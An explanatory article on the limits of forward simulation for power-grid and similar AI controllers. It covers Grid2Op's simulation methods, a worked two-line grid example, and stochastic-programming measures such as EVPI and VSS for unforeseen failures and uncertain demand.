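# Limits of forward simulation for AI controllers facing unforeseen failures and uncertain demand

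## What does it mean for a controller to simulate an action before taking it?

A controller is a system that observes a process and chooses actions on it. Examples include a simple thermostat, the software that steers a driverless car, and the control room of a national electricity grid, where people still make the decisions. Unlike a thermostat, some controllers run a candidate action through a model of the process before taking it, to predict what will follow. This is called forward simulation. A chess program does it whenever it plays out a move on an internal board before committing to it.

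The controller observes the current state of the process, proposes some actions, simulates each, and takes the one with the best predicted result. It repeats this loop when new measurements arrive, so even a controller that plans many steps ahead carries out only the first step before planning again. Control engineers have long used a version of this method, called model predictive control.

In its general form the simulated system obeys one equation:

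next state = f(state, action, disturbance)

The function f is the model. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, writes the same thing as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where k counts the time steps, x is the state, u the action and w a random disturbance. The controller measures x, with varying accuracy, and chooses u. It cannot control w, which covers everything else that changes the system, such as a lightning strike or a million people turning on their kettles.

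But the computation cannot run without values for its third input, the disturbance. A common shortcut is to use fixed, nominal values, such as the forecast demand and no faults, as though they were certain. Bertsekas calls the pure form of this shortcut "somewhat flawed" and prefers a milder one, which keeps the first step's disturbance random and fixes only the later ones. He also points out that chess is a favorable case for the method because its rules don't change during a game, whereas the parameters of a physical system may change while it is running.

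### How a grid carries power, and how it fails

On an electricity grid, f is mostly circuit physics. A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to substations, the junctions where lines meet and transformers lower the voltage for local use. Operators cannot send power from a chosen power station to a chosen town. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains that power spreads over all the available paths, with more of it taking those with lower resistance. Operators cannot change a line's resistance in real time, but they can change which lines and connections are in service.

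Every power line has a thermal limit. Current heats the metal, which expands, so the line sags and current can jump to the ground. Kelly and colleagues trace the North American blackout of 2003 to one of these jumps, called a flashover. A line that stays overloaded for too long will disconnect, either because it fails or because a person or device switches it off to protect it. The power it carried moves at once to the remaining lines. If one of those exceeds its limit, it may disconnect too and push its flow onto others. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it can end in a blackout.

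The usual measure of danger is the loading ratio, a line's flow divided by its limit. A value close to one means the line is near its thermal limit (*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026).

A hypothetical example shows how the third input affects a simulation. Two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, feed a town that draws 90. Each carries 45, a loading ratio of 0.45. From this state, a controller simulates the action "do nothing" over the next five minutes three times, changing only the outside events. If nothing else happens, the ratio stays at 0.45. If lightning takes out one line, the other carries all 90 megawatts, its ratio rises to 0.9, and the town keeps its supply. If lightning takes out one line while demand climbs to 110, the remaining line's ratio reaches 1.1, and unless somebody intervenes, that line will disconnect too and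 the town will lose power.

Operators have several remedies for an overload, which Kelly and colleagues rank by cost. The cheapest is switching, which means taking a line in or out of service, or splitting and joining the busbars inside a substation, the metal bars to which lines, generators and customers connect. Removing a line reroutes the flow and can draw some of it away from the overloaded spot. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the cost of such actions as negligible. Next is redispatching, in which the operator instructs some generators to produce more and others less. This costs money because the market had already picked the cheaper generators. Disconnecting customers is the last resort. Most overloads do not trip a line instantly, so operators usually have a little time to compare the remedies, and forward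 simulation has to fit into that time.

### Why operators want learned controllers

The cheapest remedy also has the most options. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) counts 405 possible actions on a standard test grid with only 14 substations and 20 lines, or 203 after removing duplicates due to symmetry. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) uses 66,978 actions on a grid of 36 substations. There are about 4.5 billion possible sequences of two such actions, and real transmission networks have thousands of nodes.

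Operators cannot work through all this by hand. According to Kelly and colleagues, operators' existing simulation tools cannot cover the range of switching options in real time either, so operators rely on experience and a mental picture of the network. That worked well enough when power came from large plants whose output they controlled, but wind and solar make the flows harder to predict. Demand is also growing. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that energy consumption in the Netherlands will rise by 30% between 2024 and 2033 while the share of controllable sources falls by roughly 40%. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that operators increasingly see switching as a cost-effective complement to curtailing generation and shedding load, but that large-scale reconfiguration takes too much computation to do in real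 time.

Hence the interest in learned controllers, which engineers train from data or simulated experience instead of writing out every rule. The usual method on grids is reinforcement learning. An agent (the learning program) observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule that links states to actions, so as to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

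$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. The designer chooses the reward, which on a grid might penalise heavy line loadings or wasted energy, though Zetto and colleagues got their best results from a binary signal for survival.

Trial and error on a live grid would cause real blackouts, so controllers train in a simulator, most often Grid2Op, an open-source package from the French grid operator RTE. Zetto and colleagues report around 40 million training steps for an agent that searches ahead, compared with about 100,000 for a strong competing agent that does not.

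That comparison separates two uses of simulation. An agent can train on simulated experience and then, once in service, respond to each state without looking ahead, or it can keep simulating candidate actions when it has to make a decision. Many of the strongest grid agents simulate actions before choosing one. According to van der Sar and colleagues, one of the two winners in 2019, the first year of RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network competition series, simulated the actions that its neural network ranked highest and took the best. The 2021 runner-up hardly needed a neural network for this step. When the grid was in danger, it simulated all 208 actions on a prepared shortlist and picked the one that left the lowest maximum loading. Zetto and colleagues' agents simulate sequences of actions, building a tree of possible futures with up to 250 simulations per step in the baseline version.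 They start this search only when the load on the grid passes a threshold, 0.98 in the baseline, and otherwise leave the grid alone.

Simulating more candidates makes the choice safer but slower, and Dogoulis and Cordy tried to reduce this trade-off. They trained a neural network to predict the worst line loading after each action, kept the 512 most promising actions, and let a learned policy choose among those. On the 36-substation grid, this took 0.9 milliseconds per step and achieved 94.6% of the reward of an agent that simulated all its candidates one step ahead. The exhaustive agent needed 184 milliseconds, which is still very little compared with the five minutes between decisions in these simulations, so a single step of look-ahead is practical on a grid of this size. Computation time becomes a real obstacle with longer sequences and larger networks.

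### Four kinds of future event

Each simulated run needs a value for the disturbance, however well the controller searches, and how much anyone can know about that value in advance depends on the event.

Scheduled outages are easy to simulate because operators choose in advance when to take lines out for maintenance or replacement, so a simulation can begin with the line already missing. The European Union's system operation guideline, published on EUR-Lex, requires operators to include planned outages in the network they study during the planning phases. A driverless car has the same advantage when a city announces that a street will close for roadworks on Monday. Knowing the date is not enough, though, because, as Kelly and colleagues note, the network has to stay secure throughout the outage, not only at the moment of switching.

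A contingency is the sudden loss or failure of a component. Grid operators don't know whether lightning will take out a particular line tonight, but they know what kind of event it would be and can simulate it. Such a failure is a listed contingency. The EU guideline requires each operator to keep a list of contingencies and simulate every entry. The list must contain "ordinary" contingencies, meaning the loss of a single branch or injection (roughly, one line or one generator), and certain "exceptional" ones, in which several components fail together from a common cause. A grid has N-1 security if it stays within its limits after the loss of any one component on the list. For a driverless car, a traffic light that has lost power is a failure of this kind. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way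 stop, so the car has a response ready even though it cannot tell in advance which signal will fail.

Unlisted contingencies are kinds or combinations of failure that the model or the study list does not contain. Some are absent by design, because the guideline does not require operators to list "out-of-range" contingencies, which include simultaneous failures without a common cause. Operators must, however, add an exceptional contingency to the list if weather, such as a storm, makes it much more probable.

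The blackout of 28 April 2025 in continental Spain and Portugal comes closest to a recent grid example. Voltages rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another, a different mechanism from the overheating lines described above. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, called it a "first of its kind event", and the briefing slides from ENTSO-E (2026) describe it as the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. Operators could not have learned from any earlier European blackout how the whole sequence would run, although some of the steps may have been on their lists.

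A road example is the power failure that put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over, and the company suspended its service until the following evening, as reported in Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo had planned for individual dark signals, and by its count the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, but the system handled the combination badly. The cars sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

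Stochastic demand is demand that varies partly at random. No one can forecast when a single kettle will be switched on, but operators routinely forecast, with some error, the total demand from a country's kettles, ovens and heaters at six o'clock on a winter evening. Unlike a contingency, which may never happen, demand is always present, and the uncertainty is in the amount. The output of wind and solar farms fluctuates in a similar way, which is one reason Kelly and colleagues see grid operation changing from a deterministic control problem into a stochastic one.

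Waymo's confirmation requests are also demand in this sense. On an ordinary day their number presumably varies around an average that the company can provide capacity for. On 20 December the power failure that darkened the signals also drove up the requests, and a forecast based on ordinary Saturdays would have given little warning of the increase.

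## What does a simulated step compute, and what does it leave out?

Whoever writes a simulator chooses where its disturbance value comes from. The documentation for RTE's Grid2Op sets out the calculation in order, so readers can trace that choice. Grid2Op also gives an agent several ways to look ahead, and each sets the disturbance value differently.

All of them try to predict the result of the step that moves a Grid2Op episode forward, usually by five minutes. That step is also run in software, but its result is the actual grid state the agent faces next.

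### The step the agent is trying to predict

Before an episode begins, Grid2Op loads a table of time series with one row per step. According to Grid2Op's account of its decision process, each row holds what every customer would consume and every generator would produce if the lines could carry unlimited power. Demand for the whole episode is therefore fixed before the agent first acts, but the agent sees only the current row.

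When the agent acts, the program moves to the next row. It works out what each generator can produce, given the agent's requests and the generator's ramp limit (the most its output can change in one step). It then disconnects any lines that the agent has switched off, that are due for maintenance, or that have been attacked by the opponent, the part of the environment that disconnects lines without warning the agent. A solver calculates the power flow, meaning the voltages and line currents that fit these inputs. If it finds no solution, the episode ends, which is how Grid2Op represents a blackout.

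If there is a solution, the program imitates the grid's protective devices. It compares the current on each line with the line's limit and disconnects any line that is too far over the limit or has been over it for too long. The other lines now carry more, so the program calls the solver again and repeats the check until no further line trips. A cascading failure in Grid2Op is a series of passes through this loop. The agent receives its new observation only after the loop ends. The observation includes every line's loading ratio and a count of how long each overload has lasted.

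### Looking ahead with the forecast

The function `obs.simulate` takes a candidate action and returns the observation the agent could expect after it, the reward, and a flag showing whether the episode would have ended. According to Grid2Op's *Observation* page, the calculation starts from the current observation and takes demand and generation from a forecast the environment has already computed, usually for five minutes ahead. The forecast also includes scheduled maintenance.

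If the environment has forecasts for later steps, an agent can look further ahead in two ways. It can request, for example, the state three steps from now, and the program then makes a single calculation with the third step's forecast, skipping the first two steps. The result can show a line still in service that would have tripped at the second step after being overloaded for too long. The agent can also simulate one step at a time, starting each from the previous result, so that the simulation includes lines tripping after prolonged overloads.

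A newly overloaded line may stay connected for a few steps before the protection acts. An agent that simulates a single step and checks only whether the episode would have ended can therefore miss an overload that will end it ten minutes later.

`obs.simulate` uses forecast values rather than the next row of the table. The developers state that these forecasts will differ from the values that arrive, since nobody knows the future.

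Grid2Op's documentation is less clear about how a simulated step treats the opponent. Its description of the decision process still has a "TODO" where it should explain attacks and forecasts, so the answer has to be inferred from the rest of the documentation.

A simulated step almost certainly leaves out a new attack. The forecasts cover loads, generator outputs and maintenance but not attacks, and the agent gets no warning of one. In a Grid2Op tutorial, an agent does nothing for 95 steps on a small test grid. Its observation then shows no maintenance planned for line 3, but at the next step the opponent disconnects that line for 48 steps. If the agent had simulated "do nothing" just before the attack, the result would presumably have shown the line in service.

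One remark in the documentation is probably loosely worded, because taken literally it implies that `obs.simulate` accounts for attacks. The remark is about a faster function that merges an action into the current observation without calculating any flows. The developers list what this function ignores, including attacks, the rules of the game and the protective devices, and advise anyone who cares about those things to use `obs.simulate`. The simulation does cover the rules and the protective devices, but nothing in the forecast could reveal which line the opponent will attack.

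The loss of a line to an attack is unexpected for only one step. After that, the agent's observation shows the line as disconnected, with a countdown of the steps that must pass before anyone can reconnect it. Since `obs.simulate` builds on the current observation, the line should also be missing from the simulated grid, and an attempt to reconnect it early should fail there as it does in the real step. In the tutorial, the countdown is 47 right after the attack. Operators waiting for a repair crew don't always have such a precise number.

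The opponent can also know more than the agent. According to Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* page, it "can view time step t+1", and the function that chooses its attack receives the action the agent has just taken. The opponent may therefore see the actual next row of data, which the agent only has a forecast of. Some opponents don't use this information and pick lines at random from a list, but a designer could in principle write one that disconnects a line when demand is about to exceed the forecast.

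### Looking ahead with other numbers

With the Simulator class, the user supplies the demand and generation or keeps the current values, so the simulation does not depend on the forecast. An example on Grid2Op's *Simulator* page raises every load and every generator's output by 5% and checks whether the solver still finds a solution. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* page describes a longer version in which an agent raises demand and generation in small increments up to 10% and prefers the action that keeps the grid free of overloads through the most increments. The user can also disconnect lines to see whether the grid could still operate without them.

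The drawback of this freedom is that no time passes between one simulated state and the next. In a real step, an agent that has switched a line must wait for a cooldown to end before switching it again. The Simulator class has no cooldowns, so a plan can switch the same line back and forth in ways the real environment would not allow. Batteries do not run down either, so a plan that relies on a battery for six hours looks as good as one that relies on it for ten minutes.

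The Simulator class has no opponent and does not automatically disconnect overloaded lines. A line with a limit of 100 megawatts that carries 110 stays in service with a loading ratio of 1.1, and the program does not compute the cascade that might follow. The user has to check for overloads, as the documentation's examples do by checking that the solver found a solution and then that no ratio is above one.

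The forecast environment, by contrast, keeps nearly everything. It is a complete copy of the environment, loaded with the forecast, in which the agent can simulate several steps before taking a real one. It applies the same rules as `obs.simulate` and behaves like the real step, so cooldowns count down and overloaded lines trip. Chained calls to `obs.simulate` give much the same result. The environment's forecast data limit how many steps the agent can simulate.

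Users who want to simulate further ahead can supply their own forecasts, with each row of data giving one step. If the user leaves out generation, for example, Grid2Op keeps it at its present level, which will soon be wrong if demand is rising. The program does not check that supply and demand match, and its developers summarise the danger as "garbage in, garbage out". The documentation is also inconsistent about scheduled maintenance. According to the text, maintenance is included unless the user turns it off, but the function's listed default is off, so a careful user would set the option explicitly.

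The three methods compare as follows.

| Method | Demand and generation | How far ahead | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `obs.simulate` | The environment's forecast | Usually one step of five minutes, or more where forecasts exist | New attacks (by inference) and any departure from the forecast |
| Simulator class | Current values, or any the user chooses | Any number of states in a chain, with no time passing between them | The opponent, cooldowns, automatic line disconnection and the draining of batteries |
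| Forecast environment | The environment's forecast, or the user's own | As many steps as the forecast has | New attacks (by inference) and any departure from the forecast |

Simulating more steps does not fill the gap in the last column. If the forecast steps include no attack, an agent can simulate a hundred of them without computing how an attack would affect the grid.

### Two lines and a 100-megawatt load

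A variant of the earlier two-line example, now with a choice of actions, shows how much these omissions can matter. Two equal lines, each with a limit of 80 megawatts, feed a load of 100. Next to the load stands a generator whose power costs more than power from elsewhere. The agent has two candidate actions. Action A does nothing. Action B runs the local generator at 30 megawatts, so that the lines have to bring in only 70. (The example ignores losses and measures loading in megawatts, whereas Grid2Op uses current.)

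The agent simulates both actions on the current state. Each line carries 50 megawatts under A and 35 under B. Both actions are safe and A is cheaper, so the agent chooses A.

Then one line fails. Under A, the other line has to carry all 100 megawatts, a quarter more than its limit. Unless somebody intervenes, it will trip and the load will lose its supply. Under B, the other line would have carried 70 megawatts, and the grid would have kept working.

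B also fails if demand is 15% higher when the line fails. The load then draws 115 megawatts and the local generator still supplies 30, which leaves 85 for a line that can carry 80.

The full set of results, with loading ratios in brackets, looks like this:

| What happens | Action A: flow per line | Action B: flow per line |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 MW (0.63) | 35 MW (0.44) |
| Demand rises by 15% | 57.5 MW (0.72) | 42.5 MW (0.53) |
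| One line fails | 100 MW (1.25), overload | 70 MW (0.88) |
| One line fails and demand rises by 15% | 115 MW (1.44), overload | 85 MW (1.06), overload |

Every number in the table is correct. When the agent chose A, the simulation had correctly predicted whether the grid would stay within its limits if nothing else changed. But safety depends on whether the grid will stay within its limits across everything that might reasonably happen, and one simulated step covers only one row of the table.

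The second row shows how a stress test can miss a weakness. A rise in demand does no harm while both lines are in service. Under A, demand could climb to 160 megawatts before either line reached its limit, so both actions would pass a test that raised demand by 10%, and the test would not reveal that A depends on having two lines. With one line gone, B can tolerate a rise of at most 10%. Testing the line loss and the demand rise separately would not have revealed that B fails when they coincide.

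The table also has no natural last row, so somebody has to decide where it ends. Running the local generator at 35 megawatts instead of 30 would be just enough to cover the fourth case. But both lines might fail together, and then only a local generator big enough for the whole load would help. Each row also requires another solver run for every candidate action. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), working at RTE, considered heavy use of simulation during operation too computationally demanding for increasingly complex grids, and proposed training controllers against an opponent instead.

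A may still be the right choice. If lines almost never fail and the customer can tolerate an interruption, paying for local generation all year may be a waste, but the table doesn't include the probability of a failure or the cost of a blackout. A might also be safe if the local generator can start after the failure and supply 20 megawatts before the second line trips. With a ramp limit of 10 megawatts per step, reaching 20 takes two steps, or ten minutes. Whether the line lasts that long at a ratio of 1.25 depends on its protection settings, and the agent can't find out by simulating a grid with both lines working.

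### Wrong simulations and incomplete ones

The agent in the example had a perfect model. Real models also have errors, which are a separate problem. A simulation is wrong if its model f gives a false result even with the right inputs, or if the state was measured badly. It is incomplete if f is sound but the actual disturbance differs from the one entered into the simulation.

Suppose that on a hot day each of the two lines can carry only 65 megawatts, but the model still uses a limit of 80. The agent simulates B with one line out, finds a ratio of 0.88 and concludes that the grid will hold. In fact, the remaining line will carry 70 megawatts and overheat. The simulation included the right event but gave the wrong answer because the model's limit was wrong, which better measurements of the line would fix.

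Grid2Op has errors of this sort, some of them deliberate. It can use different solvers for the real step and for `obs.simulate`, which its developers say reflects the fact that no power-flow model captures all of reality. Another discrepancy comes from ramp limits. Suppose a generator can raise its output by at most 5 megawatts per step and the agent requests all 5, but the time series already has the output rising by 2. In the real step, the agent gets only the remaining 3. If the agent instead simulates the request on the current step, the program has no previous step to compare with, so it allows the full 5, an error of 2 megawatts even when the forecast is perfect.

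Others were bugs. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, a copy of the package's release notes, lists several that the developers fixed in version 1.11.0. When an agent tried to reconnect a line without naming the busbar, `obs.simulate` could do something different from the real step. Earlier simulations could affect the results of some simulated actions. The forecast environment sometimes started with the wrong connections. Any of these bugs could have led an agent to make bad decisions.

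An engineer can usually tell the two problems apart after the event by rerunning the simulation with the actual demand and failure. If the result matches what the grid did, the model was sound and the original run was incomplete. If it doesn't, something in the model or the measurements was wrong. In the two-line example, rerunning A with one line out puts 100 megawatts on the other, as happened. A more accurate solver would not have changed the agent's choice, because the original answer of 50 megawatts per line was already exact.

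By this test, an error in forecast demand makes a simulation incomplete, though part of the error may be correctable. If the forecast is 5% too low every evening, somebody can correct that, but the random error will remain.

The test does not work when the model cannot represent what happened. The protections that Grid2Op itself imitates respond to the current on lines, whereas the Iberian blackout came from overvoltage. Users can connect Grid2Op to a solver that simulates protective devices in more detail, and the right solver might let them replay such a sequence. Without it, the simulation has both faults, since the event is missing from the inputs and the mechanism is missing from f. An unlisted contingency can involve a missing mechanism like this, which is hard to add in advance because engineers would first have to realise that it matters.

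## Why can a better simulator not show which event will come?

With a more accurate simulator, the agent in the two-line example would still have chosen the action that fails when a line is lost, because a simulator computes the effects of a disturbance but cannot determine which disturbance will occur. Stochastic programming, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions made before all the relevant facts are known, divides the resulting loss into a part that more computation can remove and a part that only more information can remove.

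### Decisions depend on past observations

The basic rule, called non-anticipativity, is that a decision may depend only on what the decision-maker has observed so far. As Daryalal, Bodur and Luedtke explain, the solution to a problem with several stages is therefore a policy, which maps all past information to the current decision. Dempster (1983), in *The Expected Value of Perfect Information in the Optimal Evolution of Stochastic Systems*, wrote the rule as a constraint on a general planning problem. He showed that the standard control problem, with a state, an action and a random disturbance at each step, is a special case, so the theory applies to grid controllers as well as investment plans.

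To state the rule exactly, let a scenario ω be one complete course of outside events, and let $x_t(\omega)$ be the action at time t in that scenario. Then

$$x_t(\omega) = x_t(\omega') \quad \text{whenever } \omega \text{ and } \omega' \text{ give the same observations up to time } t.$$

Suppose that the evening passes quietly in one scenario and a line fails at ten past six in another. At six o'clock, the measurements are identical in both. The controller can simulate both scenarios in perfect detail and find that doing nothing is better in the first and running the local generator is better in the second, but it has to choose a single action at six, when the measurements don't show which scenario will happen.

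*Scenarios and Policy Aggregation in Optimization Under Uncertainty* presents an algorithm based on this idea. The algorithm groups scenarios by the information available at each stage, then repeatedly adjusts the decisions until none depends on information that is not yet available.

Non-anticipativity limits the controller to acting on what it has observed, which can be less than what has happened. Varaiya and Wets (1988), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Approaches and Computation*, treat this as the case of partial information. If a protection relay has had the wrong setting for a year and nobody has noticed, the controller must act as it would if the setting were correct. The rule still allows forecasting, because a forecast is itself an observation. If a storm warning arrives at five o'clock, the controller may act on it at six.

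### What it costs not to know

With a few more numbers, we can use the two-line example to calculate the cost of this ignorance. Demand stays at 100 megawatts. Running the local generator for the evening costs 3, a blackout costs 1,000 in the same units, and there is a 1% chance that one of the two lines fails. We assume for now that the other line would trip before anyone could start the generator, so the controller has to decide beforehand whether to run it.

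| | No failure (99%) | One line fails (1%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Action B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Best action, chosen with foreknowledge | 0 (A) | 3 (B) | 0.03 |

The theory compares three expected costs. Write c(x, ω) for the cost of action x in scenario ω, and E for the average over scenarios, weighted by their probabilities:

$$WS = E\left[\min_x c(x,\omega)\right], \qquad RP = \min_x E\left[c(x,\omega)\right], \qquad EEV = E\left[c(\bar{x},\omega)\right]$$

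WS stands for "wait and see", the cost when the controller sees the future before picking the best action for it. RP stands for "recourse problem", the cost when the controller has to decide now but weighs all the scenarios. Recourse means whatever the controller can still do after the event. Madansky (1959) already distinguished "wait-and-see" from "here-and-now" problems in *Some results and problems in stochastic linear programming*. EEV is the cost of choosing $\bar{x}$, the action that would be best if the expected future were certain, and then facing whichever future occurs.

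In the example, WS is 0.03, RP is 3 and EEV is 10. EEV here is the result of planning for the no-fault case, as a controller does when it simulates only the nominal forecast. Strictly, EEV should use the expected future, which has 1.99 lines in service and is impossible in a real grid. The choice would be the same, because 1.99 lines could carry 159 megawatts and A would look perfectly safe.

The differences between these costs have names:

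$$EVPI = RP - WS = 3 - 0.03 = 2.97$$
$$VSS = EEV - RP = 10 - 3 = 7$$

*Efficient Stochastic Programming in Julia* (2019) describes the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as the expected loss from not knowing the outcome, and the value of the stochastic solution (VSS) as the expected loss from ignoring the uncertainty.

Neither the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) nor the value of the stochastic solution (VSS) can be negative. *Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) shows why for EVPI: the recourse problem is the wait-and-see problem with the added constraint that the first decision must be the same in every scenario, and adding a constraint cannot lower the minimum expected cost. VSS cannot be negative because the solution to the recourse problem already has the lowest expected cost that any single first decision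 can achieve.

The controller can recover the 7 by computation. It simulates each action again with a line out, finds that A fails and B holds, and weighs the results. The other 2.97 is lost because the controller doesn't know whether the line will fail, and more simulation at six o'clock cannot reduce it. People rarely solved stochastic programs in practice, largely because of their complexity, and commonly bounded this second quantity, the value of perfect information, instead. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution*, shifted attention to the first quantity. Birge gave bounds on the gain from solving the stochastic program rather than one that replaces the random quantities with their expected values, which is closer to the choice an engineer has.

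Weighing requires a probability, but the power-flow solver does not produce one. One of Grid2Op's example agents chooses actions without one. It simulates every candidate action with each of five chosen lines disconnected in turn, and picks the action with which the grid survives the most disconnections. In the two-line example, this count would favour B whatever the chance of a failure. The table below shows when B is the wrong choice.

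| Chance that a line fails | WS | RP, with best action | EEV | EVPI | VSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 1 (A) | 1 | 0.997 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 3 (B) | 10 | 2.97 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3 (B) | 100 | 2.7 | 97 |

B is worth choosing only if the chance of a failure exceeds 0.3%. At lower chances, the nominal plan is already the better choice, so simulating the failure saves nothing. As the chance rises past 0.3%, the value of weighing rises quickly and the value of foresight slowly falls, because a controller loses little by always preparing for a failure that is likely on most evenings.

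The probability of an event may also depend on the controller's action. For example, a heavily loaded line is more likely to fail, and Grid2Op's opponent can respond to the agent's last action. Varaiya and Wets point out that such optimisation problems lose many of the properties that make ordinary ones solvable.

Unlike a better simulator, better information can reduce the 2.97. Suppose a weather service issues storm warnings on 10% of evenings. A line fails on 9.1% of those evenings and on only 0.1% of the others, so the overall chance is still 1%. The controller now runs the generator on warned evenings, at a cost of 3, and leaves it off on the rest, at an expected cost of 1. The average cost is 1.2, which is 1.8 less than the previous best. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (Avriel and Williams, 1970) describes EVPI as an upper bound on what such a service is worth,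 so this operator should never pay more than 2.97 an evening for warnings of line failures, even perfect ones.

Dempster proved that, at the margin, perfect information about the future tends to be worth more the sooner it arrives. In the example, a warning that comes too late to start the generator has no value.

Varaiya and Wets offer another way to understand the 2.97. They treat non-anticipativity as a constraint with a price, and they credit Evstigneev with interpreting that price as an insurance premium. Suppose a controller can see the future, but receives 3 for running the generator on a quiet evening and pays 297 for running it when a line fails. These payments average zero, because 0.99 × 3 equals 0.01 × 297. Running the generator then costs nothing on a quiet evening and 300 on a bad one, which is still far less than a blackout. It is therefore a best choice in each scenario, and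 its average cost is 3, the same as for a controller without foresight.

The relative size of the two losses varies widely. *Securing the Flow* (2026), a study of protecting seaborne energy supplies when a shipping chokepoint is disrupted, modelled nine scenarios. Weighing all nine saved 787, about 1.3% of total cost, compared with planning on expected values. Perfect information would have saved only another 16, or 0.03%. *Building Conflict Uncertainty into Electricity Planning* (2019), a study of South Sudan, warns that decisions that ignore uncertainty can still perform badly even when the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is small.

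But that figure of 16 measures the value of knowing which of the nine scenarios will occur. It does not account for a tenth scenario that the modellers left out.

### Events with zero probability in the model

Many planning methods draw scenarios at random from a model instead of working through a complete list. If the model gives an event probability p, the chance that it never appears in N independent draws is

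$$(1-p)^N$$

An event with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 draws, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of not appearing in 1,000. More computation therefore helps with rare events that the model contains. An event with probability zero in the model will not appear, however many draws are made.

The event also adds nothing to the expected loss. Each scenario's loss is multiplied by its probability, and any finite loss multiplied by zero is zero.

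Suppose the model of the two-line grid covers only single failures, but there is a further 1% chance that a storm brings down both lines together. The operator has a third option, action C, which generates all 100 megawatts locally at a cost of 10.

| | Expected cost in the model | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 20 |
| Action B | 3 | 13 |
| Action C | 10 | 10 |

The controller chooses B when C is cheaper. Nothing in its results would make an engineer suspicious, because B costs exactly 3 in every sampled future, and more samples would only make the estimate look more certain.

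Learning from experience does not necessarily correct this. If the controller updates its scenario probabilities by Bayes' rule, it multiplies each event's old probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence, so an event that starts at zero stays at zero. A probability model with long tails doesn't solve the problem either. A bell curve for demand gives some chance, however tiny, to almost any level of demand, but none to the loss of a line, because it describes only demand.

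Somebody has to add the missing event to the simulator. An entry called "something else" with a probability of 1% is not enough, because the solver can't calculate a power flow without data on which lines are out and how much power each customer draws. Engineers can avoid probabilities by designing against every disturbance in a stated set, but any event outside the set is still missing.

A controller can be prepared for an event that nobody foresaw, because a simulator usually needs to model only the event's effect and not its cause. Lightning, careless excavation and a cyberattack can all disconnect the same power line, and a controller that has simulated the loss of that line is prepared for all three, even if nobody thought of the excavation. Giving an event zero probability does harm when the event involves a combination of inputs that the model never generates or a physical effect that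 f cannot represent.

### Looking further ahead

Some consequences take time to appear. For example, a line may trip after a prolonged overload. A controller therefore often needs to simulate more than one step, and each step is less reliable than the one before.

Failures are the easiest part to calculate. If there is a 0.1% chance of a line failure in each five-minute step, a no-fault simulation of the next step has a 99.9% chance of being right about failures. A day has 288 steps, so the chance that no line fails all day is 0.999 to the power of 288, or 75%. A no-fault simulation of a whole day is therefore wrong on one day in four.

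Forecast errors accumulate too. If demand drifts from the forecast by an independent random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps. It reaches about 3.5 megawatts after an hour and 17 after a day. The error from a steady bias grows faster. A forecast that misses a rise of 0.1 megawatts in every step is 29 megawatts too low by the end of the day.

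Errors in the model feed on themselves because each simulated state is the starting point for the next. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L. The error after k steps is then at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

When L is below one, the process damps old errors and the total error stays bounded. With ε at 1 megawatt and L at 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 megawatts. With L at 1.1, the bound reaches 21 megawatts after twelve steps and grows faster with each step.

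Grids also have thresholds, where a small error can become a large one. A simulation might put 79 megawatts on a line with a limit of 80 and keep the line in service for the rest of the simulated day. If the true flow is 81 and nobody intervenes, protection equipment may disconnect the line after a few steps, while the simulation continues to calculate flows as if the line were still connected.

These errors are the main reason to plan again whenever new measurements arrive. Restarting the simulation from those measurements removes the error that has built up in the simulated state, but the new forecast begins to drift immediately. The best horizon is therefore long enough to include the slowest consequence that matters, but not much longer.

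### Plans that can react

Most of the errors described so far make an action look safer than it is. Long simulations can also make an action look riskier than it is, because they must make assumptions about what the controller will do later.

The simplest strategy in Grid2Op's documentation is to take one action and then do nothing for as long as the grid keeps running. The agent simulates this for each candidate action and picks the one that keeps the grid running longest. This is a fixed plan, because its later actions do not depend on what happens. A real controller would respond if a line overheated, so simulating a fixed plan can predict a blackout that the controller would have prevented.

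Suppose the operator in the two-line example has another option, S, which keeps the local generator warm for the evening at a cost of 0.5, so that it can start before the second line trips. As a fixed plan, S is the worst choice, because the operator pays for standby but never starts the generator, and the expected cost is 10.5. With the rule "start the generator if a line fails", the operator pays 0.5 every evening and another 3 on one evening in a hundred, or 0.53 on average, which is much cheaper than B. A controller that compares only fixed plans will never choose S, because S is useful only if the operator can decide later to start the generator, and fixed plans leave out that decision.

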